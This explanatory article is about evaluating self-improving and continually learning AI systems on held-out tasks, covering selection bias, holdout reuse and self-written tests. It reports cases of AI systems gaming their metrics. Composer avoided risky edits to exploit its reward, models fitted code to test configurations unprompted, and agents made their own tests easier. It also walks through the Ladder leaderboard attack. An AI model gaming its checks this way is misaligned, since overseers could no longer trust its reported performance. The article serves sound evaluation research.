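# Independent held-out evaluation of self-improving and continually learning AI systems

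## Systems that keep changing, and what it means to hold data out

Independent held-out evaluation means testing an AI system on tasks that played no part in shaping it, with someone other than the developer in charge of the test. It matters most for systems that keep changing after their developers have built them. Most AI products do not change much after that point. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers freeze those weights at release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database.

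Researchers and companies now also build systems that retrain their own weights, store lessons from past work, or rewrite the instructions and code they run on. Developers usually report progress as a rising score on a set of tasks, but often the system kept changes because they raised that same score. In that case, a reader can't tell from the rise alone whether the system got better at its job or only at those tasks.

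### The update loop

An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act: search a website, run a program, send a reply. The prompts, tools and code around the model make up its harness. An agent changes itself through an update loop, which Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, break into three operations. The system, or a program working on its behalf, proposes a candidate, meaning a changed version of itself. Something then scores or criticises the candidate, for example by running it on test tasks. Retention comes last: a rule decides whether the candidate replaces the current version. With A for the system and t for the round, the whole cycle is

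Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

where P produces the candidate, F returns it together with the feedback, and R picks what survives. The next round starts from whatever R kept, so a bad change can travel into every later version. Any score that steers this cycle is an internal metric.

A change counts as an update only if it lasts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's lasting configuration from the temporary contents of a single job, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan. If a chatbot accepts a correction but loses it when the conversation ends, the correction is not an update.

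Retention rules vary widely. Some require only that the modified code still runs, while others require a higher benchmark score or weigh the gain against the extra cost. A-MEM, a memory system for agents, adds new records without any performance check. Strict rules can reject useful edits. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent whose web searches keep failing and whose first edit only improves its error logs. A rule that requires a higher score would reject this edit because the score doesn't change, even though the new logs later expose the bug.

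### Weights, memory and harness

The update channel is the part of the system that changes, which can be the weights, the stored memory or the harness. Both surveys count memory as part of the harness, but it is worth treating separately because it can grow with every task while the harness code stays the same.

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) changed a model's weights by training it on its own answers. They had the model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed empty answers and one-line stubs, and did not check whether the rest were correct. They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, on the remaining answers. One model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, went from solving 42.4% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench v6 coding benchmark on the first attempt to solving 55.3%.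 Adjusting the randomness of the original model's output, with no training, raised its score to at most 43.5%. They argue that the training suppresses bad options at points in a program where only one continuation is right, and preserves variety where several would work.

The headline result comes from a single pass through the loop, which people designed and started. The researchers also compared settings for their method on LiveCodeBench v6, so the benchmark was not entirely separate from development. On an older set of LiveCodeBench problems, the gain was 8.5 points instead of 12.9.

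In *ReasoningBank* (2025), Siru Ouyang and colleagues built an agent that changes through its memory while its weights stay fixed. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes lessons for later use. Each lesson has a title, a short description and the advice itself. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a later study of such lessons, uses the same format. When stored lessons are relevant to a new task, the agent retrieves them and works with them in its context. On simulated online-shopping tasks, the agent scored 46.5 with lessons from successes only and 49.7 when lessons from failures were added. If the model misjudges an attempt, the error can enter the memory as a lesson.

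*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that changes its harness by editing its own code. The system starts with one simple agent built on a frozen language model. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The program then tests the new version on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well, on a larger set. Any version that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even with a poor score, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. Useful additions included a more precise file editor and a step that makes several attempts and chooses among them.

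After 80 rounds on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score on the 50 tasks used in the search had risen from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, which includes those 50, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both, but the winner scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark, as one would expect if selection on a small set of tasks inflates the winner's score. The full-benchmark score still rose by 16.5 points, so the search did find a real improvement.

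The channels also carry different risks. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as quick and fairly easy to undo. Weight changes require more resources, affect the model's behaviour everywhere, and can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities that results from learning something new.

### Self-improving and continually learning

A system is self-improving if it proposes its own changes, and continually learning if it learns from a stream of new data. The Darwin Gödel Machine is self-improving but not continually learning, because it works on the same fixed benchmark throughout.

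Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a form of continual learning in which the model does not propose its own changes. According to Inc. Russia, it is meant to teach existing models about events after their training. A separate language model writes news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about the events, and the developers train the existing model on this material. To test Synapse, they invented a world with 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including a World Cup that Brazil wins in 2034, so no model could have seen the answers in its original training. Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 63.32% with one of the best rival methods, though the updated models sometimes did worse on exact figures such as wind speeds.

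ReasoningBank falls in the overlap, since the agent draws its own lessons from tasks as they come in. Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor, is harder to classify. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' reactions to the model's work, turns them into rewards and uses reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust the model's weights. Engineers designed that process, and the model proposes none of the changes. Yet Ren and colleagues' definition requires only that the agent's own activity produce the signal behind a lasting change, and Composer qualifies on that reading.

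For testing, how test material can reach a system matters more than whether the system is called self-improving or continually learning. A self-improving system may tune itself to the tasks used to score it, while a continual learner may come across the test questions in its data stream.

### An agent that revises its instructions every night

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions about refunds and late parcels. Each night the agent reads the day's conversations and drafts three new versions of its own instructions.

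The shop has 200 past requests for which its staff have recorded the right outcome. The agent tries each draft on these requests, which are its **search set**, the tasks a system uses to test and compare candidate updates. The best draft goes live if it handles at least five more of the 200 correctly than the current instructions do. This rule is the **acceptance gate**. Before any switch, the shop saves a **snapshot**, a complete copy of the agent's model weights, memory, instructions and code as they stand at midnight. The shop needs the snapshot to rerun Monday's agent on Friday, or to restore it if Tuesday's agent turns out worse. Saving only the instructions isn't enough, because the same instructions can produce different behavior once the agent has more in its memory.

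The shop also has 300 requests that neither the agent nor the gate has ever used. These are a **held-out set**, meaning tasks that played no part in producing or choosing the updates. A set can lose this status. If the shop starts using these requests in the gate before each switch, they help choose the updates and are no longer held out for later versions. The shop therefore keeps another 300 requests in a locked file as a **final test**. It uses them only to report how Friday's snapshot compares with Monday's, never to accept or reject an update.

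Suppose that over the week the agent goes from 140 to 170 correct answers on the search set, and from 210 to 216 on the final test. The shop could advertise the 15-percentage-point gain on the search set. But the evidence of how much better the agent will do with new customers is the gain on the final test, which is 2 points and, on 300 requests, may well be luck.

### Held out is not the same as independent

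Whether the system has seen the tasks is one matter, and who runs the test is another. An independent evaluator is a person or body that neither builds the system nor lets its builder choose the tasks, the scoring or what is published. The shop's agent could face any of four tests:

| | Held-out requests | Requests the agent has already used |
|---|---|---|
| **The shop runs the test** | The shop scores Friday's snapshot on its locked file. | The shop reports the score on the 200 search requests. |
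| **An outsider runs the test** | A consumer organisation writes new requests, scores the snapshot and publishes the result, good or bad. | An auditor reruns the agent on the 200 search requests and confirms the shop's figure. |

The auditor's visit establishes that the shop reported its number honestly, but not how the agent will treat a customer it has never met. Public benchmarks can have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues compared their self-editing agent with an open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. They also think language models' training data probably includes SWE-bench. Reproducing a score guards against a false report but doesn't rule out memorised answers.

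The same researchers also ran held-out tests. They tested the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench on Polyglot, which its search had not used, and it scored 28.9%, against 14.2% for the starting agent. The gain was smaller for the agent that had evolved on Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent.

In a newer example, a model edited its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported on work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, who gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and to graded answers on mathematics practice problems. The model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In one version of the experiment, eight reported sessions produced three submitted edits. The best raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had never seen.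 Another added 4.0 points, and the third added 0.5, too little to distinguish from chance. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Ten days after the paper appeared, the newspaper had found no independent replication.

Held-out tests run by developers deserve some weight because they address the most obvious way a score can mislead. But the developer still decides which tasks to hold out, how many attempts to make and whether to publish a disappointing result.

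### A score belongs to one snapshot

If a system never changes, its score at release continues to describe its performance on similar work. Cursor, however, can update Composer's weights as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs the new version through its own test suites as an acceptance gate, to check that it has not become significantly worse. A gate that compares each version only with the one before can miss slow decline. If every update lowered the score by a fifth of a point, too little to notice, twenty updates would lower it by four points, in little more than four days at Composer's fastest pace. Comparing the latest version with an old snapshot on a final test would expose the loss.

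A system's behaviour can change in ways the original test did not cover. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Without intervention, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. An evaluation on the day of release could not have detected the change, no matter who ran it.

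Medicine has mostly avoided the problem by forbidding systems to change once they are in use. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, most AI-based medical devices stay locked after approval, and every improvement requires retraining and fresh validation. A locked program can still become less accurate if a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients. Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden have proposed a framework, AEGIS, that sets the rules for updates in advance. A new version can be approved, approved with conditions, sent to clinicians for review or rejected, and a separate alarm monitors the version already in use.

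## Why a score that steers updates stops measuring them

The shop's agent gained 15 percentage points on the requests used to choose its updates, and 2 points on other requests. Luck can produce such a gap without anyone cheating, because the winner of many noisy comparisons has usually been lucky. So can leakage, when a developer reuses a hidden test and its answers gradually shape the candidates. If a system writes its own tests, the results may look much the same after a good update and a bad one. Theory gives the expected size of the error from luck, an upper bound on the error from leakage, and, for self-written tests, a lower bound on the gate's combined error rates. All three results depend on assumptions that a real update loop may violate.

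### The luckiest candidate wins

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each task on a 100-task test. The standard error of its score, the typical distance from 50%, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If an update loop proposes 20 candidates that are all exactly this good, with results independent of one another, their average score will be close to 50%. But the best candidate will score about 59%, because the largest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the middle. If the loop keeps this candidate and reports its score, the result will look like a 9-point gain even though the system hasn't improved. On 100 fresh tasks, the same candidate will average 50%.

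This selection bias grows slowly as the number of candidates increases, and the best of 100 would score about 62.5%. Adding tasks reduces the bias, so with 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the best of 20 would score about 53%.

Real candidates are rarely independent, since they usually descend from the same parent and fail on many of the same tasks. If the correlation between their scores were 0.75, the winner's bonus would halve, to a little under 5 points. Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner's lead is partly skill, though luck accounts for more of it when the candidates are closer in quality.

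The shop's gate requires a lead of five requests out of 200. Suppose the current instructions handle 70% of requests and have a recorded score of 140. A new draft that is no better will still reach 145 about 24% of the time. With three independent drafts of this kind a night, at least one will pass on about 57% of nights. An update that passes the gate without improving held-out performance is a false accept. Its lucky score becomes the new bar, which makes the next false accept harder, but the recorded score never comes back down.

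Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this problem the winner's curse. They separate the question of which candidate looked best on the tasks used in the search from the question of how well the search procedure's output would do on new tasks, on average, if someone ran the whole procedure again. A single reported score tends to blur the two, and anyone deciding whether to use the procedure needs the answer to the second. Their reporting method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates once the search ends, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. They tested it with eleven open-weight models on the question-answering benchmark MMLU-Pro and found that correcting for selection could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

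Fresh tasks for every decision would remove the bias, but occasional mistakes would still add up over a long run. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) bounds this risk: the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is no more than the sum of the chances at each decision. Over 20 independent decisions on useless updates, a gate with a 5% error rate would accept at least one with a probability of 64%. An error rate of 0.25% per decision would keep the risk for the whole run below 5%. Lu also warns that rerunning a model with new random seeds is no substitute for new tasks, because the seeds change the model's answers but not the benchmark quirks that the search has already learned to exploit.

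### What a hidden test gives away

New tasks cost money, so developers reuse the ones they have, often while keeping them hidden from the system. If developers fix the full list of candidates before the first test, the number of tasks needed to score them all to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In an update loop, each new candidate depends on the last result, so the list isn't fixed in advance.

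Adaptive data analysis studies what happens when earlier answers from a dataset influence later questions to it. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) showed that if the tester reports the exact average on the data each time, the amount of data needed for accurate answers can grow in proportion to the number of questions. A hundred questions may need roughly a hundred times as much data as one.

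*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces an attack on machine-learning competitions that clearly shows the leak. The contestant must guess hidden yes-or-no labels and receives a score for each list of guesses.

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the majority answer among the lists kept.

Each surviving list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these slight advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the roughly 500 survivors are each right about 50.6% of the time, and their majority vote is right about 61% of the time. On any other labels, the majority vote is still right only about half the time. The contestant achieved the higher score using only the scores of the random lists, without seeing a label or learning anything about the problem.

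Revealing less about the hidden tasks limits how closely the search can fit them. Suppose the hidden set has n tasks, randomly sampled from the work the system will face, and the gate returns only "accept" or "reject" for each submission. Suppose also that everything else about the search, including its random seeds, is fixed in advance. The next candidate can then depend on the hidden tasks only through the record of past replies. After k replies there are 2ᵏ possible records, so the search can reach at most 2ᵏ different candidates, all of which could in principle be listed before anyone looks at the hidden tasks.

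For any one candidate on that list, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is off by more than ε:

P(|measured score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one candidate on the list has a score this misleading is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2ᵏ × 2 exp(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the total equal to a tolerable failure probability d and solving for ε gives

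ε = √[(k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / 2n]

With probability at least 1 − d, the measured score of the candidate that the search reaches after k replies is within ε of its true score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this counting argument, which applies to any kind of reply as long as one can count the possible records.

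With 1,000 tasks and d = 0.05, the bound is 4.3 points for a candidate chosen before any replies and 9.4 points after 20 of them. Getting back to 4.3 points would take about 4,760 tasks. Exact scores cost far more than accept-or-reject replies, because a score on 1,000 tasks can take 1,001 values instead of two:

| Earlier replies | Bound if each reply is accept or reject | Bound if each reply is an exact score |
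|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 6.0 points | 13.8 points |
| 20 | 9.4 points | 26.6 points |
| 100 | 19.1 points | 58.9 points |

These figures are upper limits. They assume a search that makes the most damaging possible use of every reply, and most searches will do much less harm. The limits also rely on assumptions that can fail. If the model saw the tasks in training, or an error log lists the ones it failed, information has reached the search by another route and the count of 2ᵏ records is too low. If next month's customers ask for different things, the "true score" in the formula still describes last month's customers.

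The Ladder mechanism, Blum and Hardt's remedy for leaderboards, uses the same counting argument. It compares each submission with the contestant's previous best. If the new score is better by at least a fixed step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the previous best stays on display, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not clearly better. With a step of one point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, even over many thousands of submissions. A complete record of the feedback needs to list only those improvements and when they occurred.

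For k submissions, the Ladder's worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). A leaderboard that shows nearly exact scores can have an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. The guarantee covers the best score so far, not the score of every submission. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that the guarantee also weakens when a contestant has many accounts, since the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. It weakens in much the same way when a developer runs ten searches against one hidden set and pools the findings.

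*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) adapts the Ladder to AI agents that do machine-learning research, and reduces each reply to one bit indicating whether the submission improved. It allows 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49, compared with more than 500 trillion possible sequences if those 49 replies could vary freely. On a hidden set of 5,000 examples, the guaranteed error bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

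Another approach adds noise, as in Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm. The tester compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the tester returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the tester returns the hidden score plus random noise, and the developer uses up part of a fixed budget. The noise limits the influence of any single hidden example on the reply, which makes it harder for the search to overfit to the hidden data. The developer can then ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them expose overfitting.

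*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improves the guarantees for noisy answers. It also recounts proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions in the worst case. The Ladder avoids this limit only because it gives no estimate for submissions that fail to improve.

### When the system supplies the evidence

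A larger hidden test reduces both luck and leakage, but it helps less when the system writes the tests and they share its blind spots. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite a program and its tests in the same round. This produces a self-score, which comes from tests that the system wrote or can edit. A high self-score may mean that the program got better, that the tests got easier, or that the tests repeat the program's own mistaken assumption.

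Their theoretical result concerns any gate that relies only on evidence visible to the agent, such as its tests, their output and the history of earlier decisions. Call an update bad if it makes real performance worse, and good otherwise. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a good update, and β the probability that it accepts a bad one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the visible evidence differs between good and bad updates on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference, across everything the agent could observe, in how often an observation such as "all my tests pass" occurs after good updates and after bad ones. TV is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases, and 1 if the evidence is always enough to tell them apart.

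Whatever rule the gate follows, it accepts good updates with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β. The difference, 1 − α − β, can't be larger than TV, because acceptance is an event and TV is the largest difference between good and bad updates in the probability of any event.

Suppose an agent's tests all pass after 95% of good updates and 65% of bad ones, and no other observation separates the two better. The total variation distance (TV) between the evidence from good and bad updates is then 0.3, so for any gate, the share of good updates rejected and the share of bad updates accepted must add up to at least 0.7. A gate that accepts whenever the tests pass will reject 5% of good updates and accept 65% of bad ones. If half the proposals were bad, about 41% of the accepted updates would be bad too. A stricter gate could accept only 35% of bad updates, but it would have to reject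 at least 35% of good ones. Tossing a coin gives error rates that add up to 1, so this evidence is only somewhat better than none.

Guo and colleagues note that the bound does not show that an agent's own evidence is always uninformative. If the agent's tests are good, TV may be close to 1, and the bound then imposes almost no constraint. The bound also does not show that their remedy, a hidden outside check that returns only "accept" or "reject", is the smallest or the only one that would work. An extra signal helps only if it makes good and bad updates easier to tell apart in ways that matter once the system is in use. Estimating TV is also difficult in practice because it requires knowing which past updates were really good, which takes a measurement the agent did not produce.

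### Goodhart's law

People often group all of this under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies the idea to language models that search for better programs. Once the search can identify the test configurations, it can produce code that fits them, and the study found that frontier models did this without being prompted to act as adversaries.

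Goodhart's law is a useful warning, but it doesn't predict how far a score will drift from what it is meant to measure, and it covers problems that need different remedies. A larger test makes it less likely that a system scores best by luck, but it doesn't help if the system has made the test easy. Most familiar examples of the law also involve a fixed target, such as an exam or a sales quota, whereas an agent that edits its own tests can change the target.

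### Has reuse done much harm in practice?

Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years, against textbook advice, and it has mostly done little harm. Bertran and colleagues recount the main evidence. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over, which suggests that tuning to the old images was not the main cause of the drop. The same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred machine-learning contests on the platform Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

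That verdict was milder than the one Dwork and colleagues had reached in 2014, when they wrote that such comparisons on Kaggle frequently revealed significant overfitting. But Blum and Hardt had also found little overfitting in a photo-quality contest with 1,785 usable submissions. They suggest this is because contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder by hand. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct candidates.

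Direct evidence on whether this reassurance extends to automated search is recent. Bertran and colleagues gave research agents built on Claude Opus eight machine-learning problems, including image classification and language modelling. The agents tried up to several hundred changes per problem and saw an exact score after each one. On all eight problems, scores on the data that guided the search stayed close to scores on held-out data. Agents that received only one bit of feedback per submission did as well or slightly better on the held-out data.

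Their explanation is that good strategies are short. To test it, they compressed an agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A prompt that short can't carry many accidental details of a test set. They then gave it to a fresh agent that had no access to the steering data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

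The same agents overfitted readily when the researchers let them read the steering examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". On several problems, the researchers also used smaller or noisier steering sets. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the steering score was more than 10% better than the held-out score, often because the agent had trained on the steering examples. Since several conditions changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them contributed most to the overfitting.

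Automated search can also fail without any such encouragement. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed its methods on data from six models and saw only the prediction error on those six. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

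The size of the steering data probably explains much of the contrast. The image and language agents had steering sets of at least 5,000 examples, while the prediction agent had six models to fit. Older forms of automated tuning fall somewhere in between. A large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that choosing training settings automatically often leads to overfitting, which is usually mild but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings are worse than the defaults.

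Many self-improving agents are scored on task sets closer to the small end of the range. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on Polyglot used only 50 tasks, and for a set that size the bound above is already 19 points before any feedback from the scores. The good record of ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore weak reassurance about such searches, and none about self-written tests, because the contestants could not rewrite the questions.

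## How to build a held-out test for a system that learns

An evaluator can prevent much of the harm from luck and leakage by deciding, before an update loop starts, which tasks the system will never see and what to tell its developer about the results. Another problem is that a system that learns can learn from the test itself.

### When the test becomes a lesson

Suppose the shop tests Monday's agent on the 300 requests in its locked file with the agent's memory on. The agent gets 210 right and, like the agent in ReasoningBank, writes down lessons as it goes. On Friday the shop uses the same file again. If those lessons lead the agent to the right outcome on 30 of the 90 requests it had failed, its score will rise to 240, a gain of 10 percentage points, but it may handle a new customer no better than it did on Monday.

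Learning can also distort the results of a single test run. What the system learns from early requests may help it with later ones, so the total score combines results from slightly different versions of the system. Test material can also leak into later training. Cursor trains Composer on its users' sessions, and an evaluator who tests such a product through an ordinary account may be supplying it with training data.

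The usual remedy is to test a copy of the system and then discard the copy. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tested each agent before any learning and after each of five opportunities to update. Each time, the researchers copied the agent's stored memories or skills and ran the copy on held-out episodes. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a similar test that also keeps transcripts and scores from the held-out tasks out of later updates.

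During held-out tests, the evaluator should let the agent look things up in its memory but not add to it or reorganise it, as *EvoDisco* (2026) does. If the evaluator blocked lookups too, the test would measure the agent without its memory. That is a useful comparison, but customers will use the agent with its memory.

The evaluator may need to restore the test environment as well as the agent. If an agent cancels an order in a test database, for example, the next task has a different starting point unless the evaluator also resets the database. When a test lets such changes build up on purpose, as in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), two agents that act differently can end up facing different problems.

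### Offline and online tests

Zhou and colleagues sort tests of self-improvement by when the system can change. In an offline test, the system learns first and is then tested on held-out tasks with its updates switched off. In an online test, it keeps learning as the tasks arrive, and the evaluator measures that learning.

An offline test can support a claim about a snapshot, such as "Friday's agent handles new requests better than Monday's," but it can't show that the agent will improve again next week. An online test can support a claim about the learning process, such as "over 40 related tasks, this agent does better with its accumulated experience than without it." Because the agent changes during an online test, the result doesn't establish how good any one version is. A shop deciding whether to keep using Friday's agent needs an offline test. A company that buys a coding agent because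 the seller promises it will learn the company's software needs an online test.

Some tests let a system learn both beforehand and during the test. In one that Zhou and colleagues describe, an agent collects web-browsing routines from training examples, then adds more during the test. A single score would combine the effects of both kinds of learning, so the researchers also tested each kind alone.

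### The procedure

The steps below are for an offline test, and most of them apply to an online test too.

1. **Write down the claim.** Name the starting version, the later snapshots to compare with it, and the kind of work the claim covers.

2. **Divide the tasks before the loop starts.** The evaluator needs four separate pools: one for the search, one for the acceptance gate, one for the final test, and a retention pool that covers things the starting version could already do. Near-duplicates belong in the same pool. If a customer sent three emails about one lost parcel, putting one in the search set and another in the final test would give the answer away. *HarnessFlow* (2026) shows a simpler version of this split, with 92 customer-service tasks for the search and 186 others that the researchers used only at the end.

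3. **Write some of the final test late.** Setting tasks aside keeps them out of the update loop, but the underlying model may have met them in its original training. Tasks written after the developer collected the system's data avoid that. For a continual learner this date keeps moving, so a task that was new in March may be in the data stream by June.

4. **Save snapshots.** Keep the starting version, the final version and several in between. If another company hosts the model, record which version answered, because the host may replace it during the study.

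5. **Fix the scoring and the decision rule.** Before any results come in, choose the grader, the number of runs, the treatment of crashes, the smallest gain that will count as an improvement and the largest acceptable loss on the retention pool. *SoftModel* (2026), a study of a neural network that grows as it learns, registered every pass criterion for its standard benchmark tests before the run concerned.

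6. **Limit what goes back to the developer.** *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) does this in grades. A model that is trying to improve an agent's harness sees full results and transcripts for one group of tasks and only overall scores for a second. It has no access to the final test while it searches. If a developer uses final-test results to choose the next version, the next final test needs new tasks.

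7. **Run the test on copies.** Switch off updates, restore the saved state after every run, and keep the transcripts out of later training.

8. **Decide which changes will trigger a new test.** Any change to the weights, code, tools or underlying model should trigger at least a run of the retention pool. Memory changes too often for that, so the evaluator can set a limit in advance, such as every 500 new records or every month.

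The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs a test. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an agent that edited its own harness and broke a rule about the order of messages inside it. The snapshot with this error solved only 6 of 80 old tasks, and 66 of the runs ended in errors. After a repair, the final snapshot solved 38 tasks that the broken one had failed, and failed only one that the broken one had solved.

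The choice of tasks also affects what a score means. *Evo-Bench* (2026) favours tasks on which a better harness improves results. Its filter removed 133 of the 421 candidates in one collection because they showed no such benefit. A test built this way can distinguish two harnesses with fewer tasks, but it probably exaggerates how much a better harness would help with ordinary work, which includes many tasks of the kind the filter removes.

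### Controls

Even on held-out tasks, a system's score can rise from one test to the next for reasons other than learning. Each control below rules out some of those reasons.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Rival explanations it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen starting version | Runs the first snapshot on the same tasks and in the same week as the latest one | The new tasks were easier, or the websites and tools that the agent uses had changed |
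| Version without memory | Clears the stored state before each task and leaves the rest alone | The model could already do the tasks, or the later tasks in the sequence were easier |
| Equal computing budget | Gives every version the same model, number of attempts, and limits on text and tool use | The new version did better only because it spent more on each task |

Evaluators do not always compare updates with the frozen starting version. *ContinualDrive* (2026) scores each update to a driving system against that version. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks in its comparison did this.

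Computing budgets matter because a system can often raise its score by using more computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself several attempts at each task, but the starting agent might have improved as much if it had also been allowed several attempts. The search budget matters too, because testing more candidates gives the search more chances to find one that scores well, whether through merit or luck. HarnessOpt-Bench therefore fixes the amount of testing each search may use.

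Clearing an agent's memory removes both the work it has already done and whatever it has learned from that work. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) separates the two with three conditions. "Reset" starts afresh, "Frozen" keeps the results of earlier work but makes no further updates, and "Evolving" keeps the results and allows updates. On one level of tasks with the model GPT-6.1 Terra, all five agent frameworks did better under Frozen than under Reset, one of them by 36.37 points. Allowing updates helped less reliably. Adaptive Auto-Harness scored 3.04 points lower under Evolving than under Frozen on that level, but 7.65 points higher on the next. A simple comparison between memory and no memory would have credited learning with gains that came from keeping earlier work.

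Several of the frameworks had no working learning mechanism in some set-ups, so any gap between their Frozen and Evolving scores must have another cause, such as chance. An evaluator can use such gaps as a baseline that a real learner should clearly exceed.

*PAST-Bench* (2026) runs each agent with and without access to what earlier sessions left behind. If the difference in results is larger than shortcuts, memorised wording or outdated notes could produce, it counts as self-improvement. The benchmark also logs whether the agent read its notes, since notes it never opened cannot have helped it improve.

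### Two earlier criticisms

Before language-model agents became common, research on continual learning mostly involved neural networks that learned to classify one group of images after another. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that the usual experiments made some methods look much better than they were. They proposed five requirements for a realistic test:

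- Later tasks should resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause confusion.
- All tasks should share one set of possible answers.
- Nobody should tell the system at test time which task an example belongs to.
- The system should not be free to retrain on old tasks.
- There should be more than two tasks.

The main example used handwritten digits. A network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on through five pairs. In the popular version of the test, the network is given the pair each image comes from, so for an image of a 1 it only has to choose between 0 and 1. All the methods tested did well on this version. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, two leading methods, which protect old knowledge by discouraging changes to important weights, got only the most recent pair right. A method that generated new examples of the old digits remained nearly perfect.

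Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, found that researchers usually tried many settings for a learning method on a sequence of tasks, kept the best and reported its score on the same sequence. These settings control things such as how far each example may shift the weights. Some researchers chose them using the test data. Tuning on the whole sequence is impossible in real use, because developers must choose the settings before the later tasks arrive.

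Cha and Cho split evaluation into two phases. They chose settings on a sequence built from one set of image classes, then trained and scored each method on a sequence with the same structure but different classes. In the first phase, newer methods mostly beat older ones, as their inventors had reported. In the second, on one set of ImageNet classes, several of the newest fell below methods published years earlier, although one older leader, DER, remained at the top. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods fell short of their published results. The drop in rank is better evidence of this than any drop in accuracy, since the second set of images could simply have been harder.

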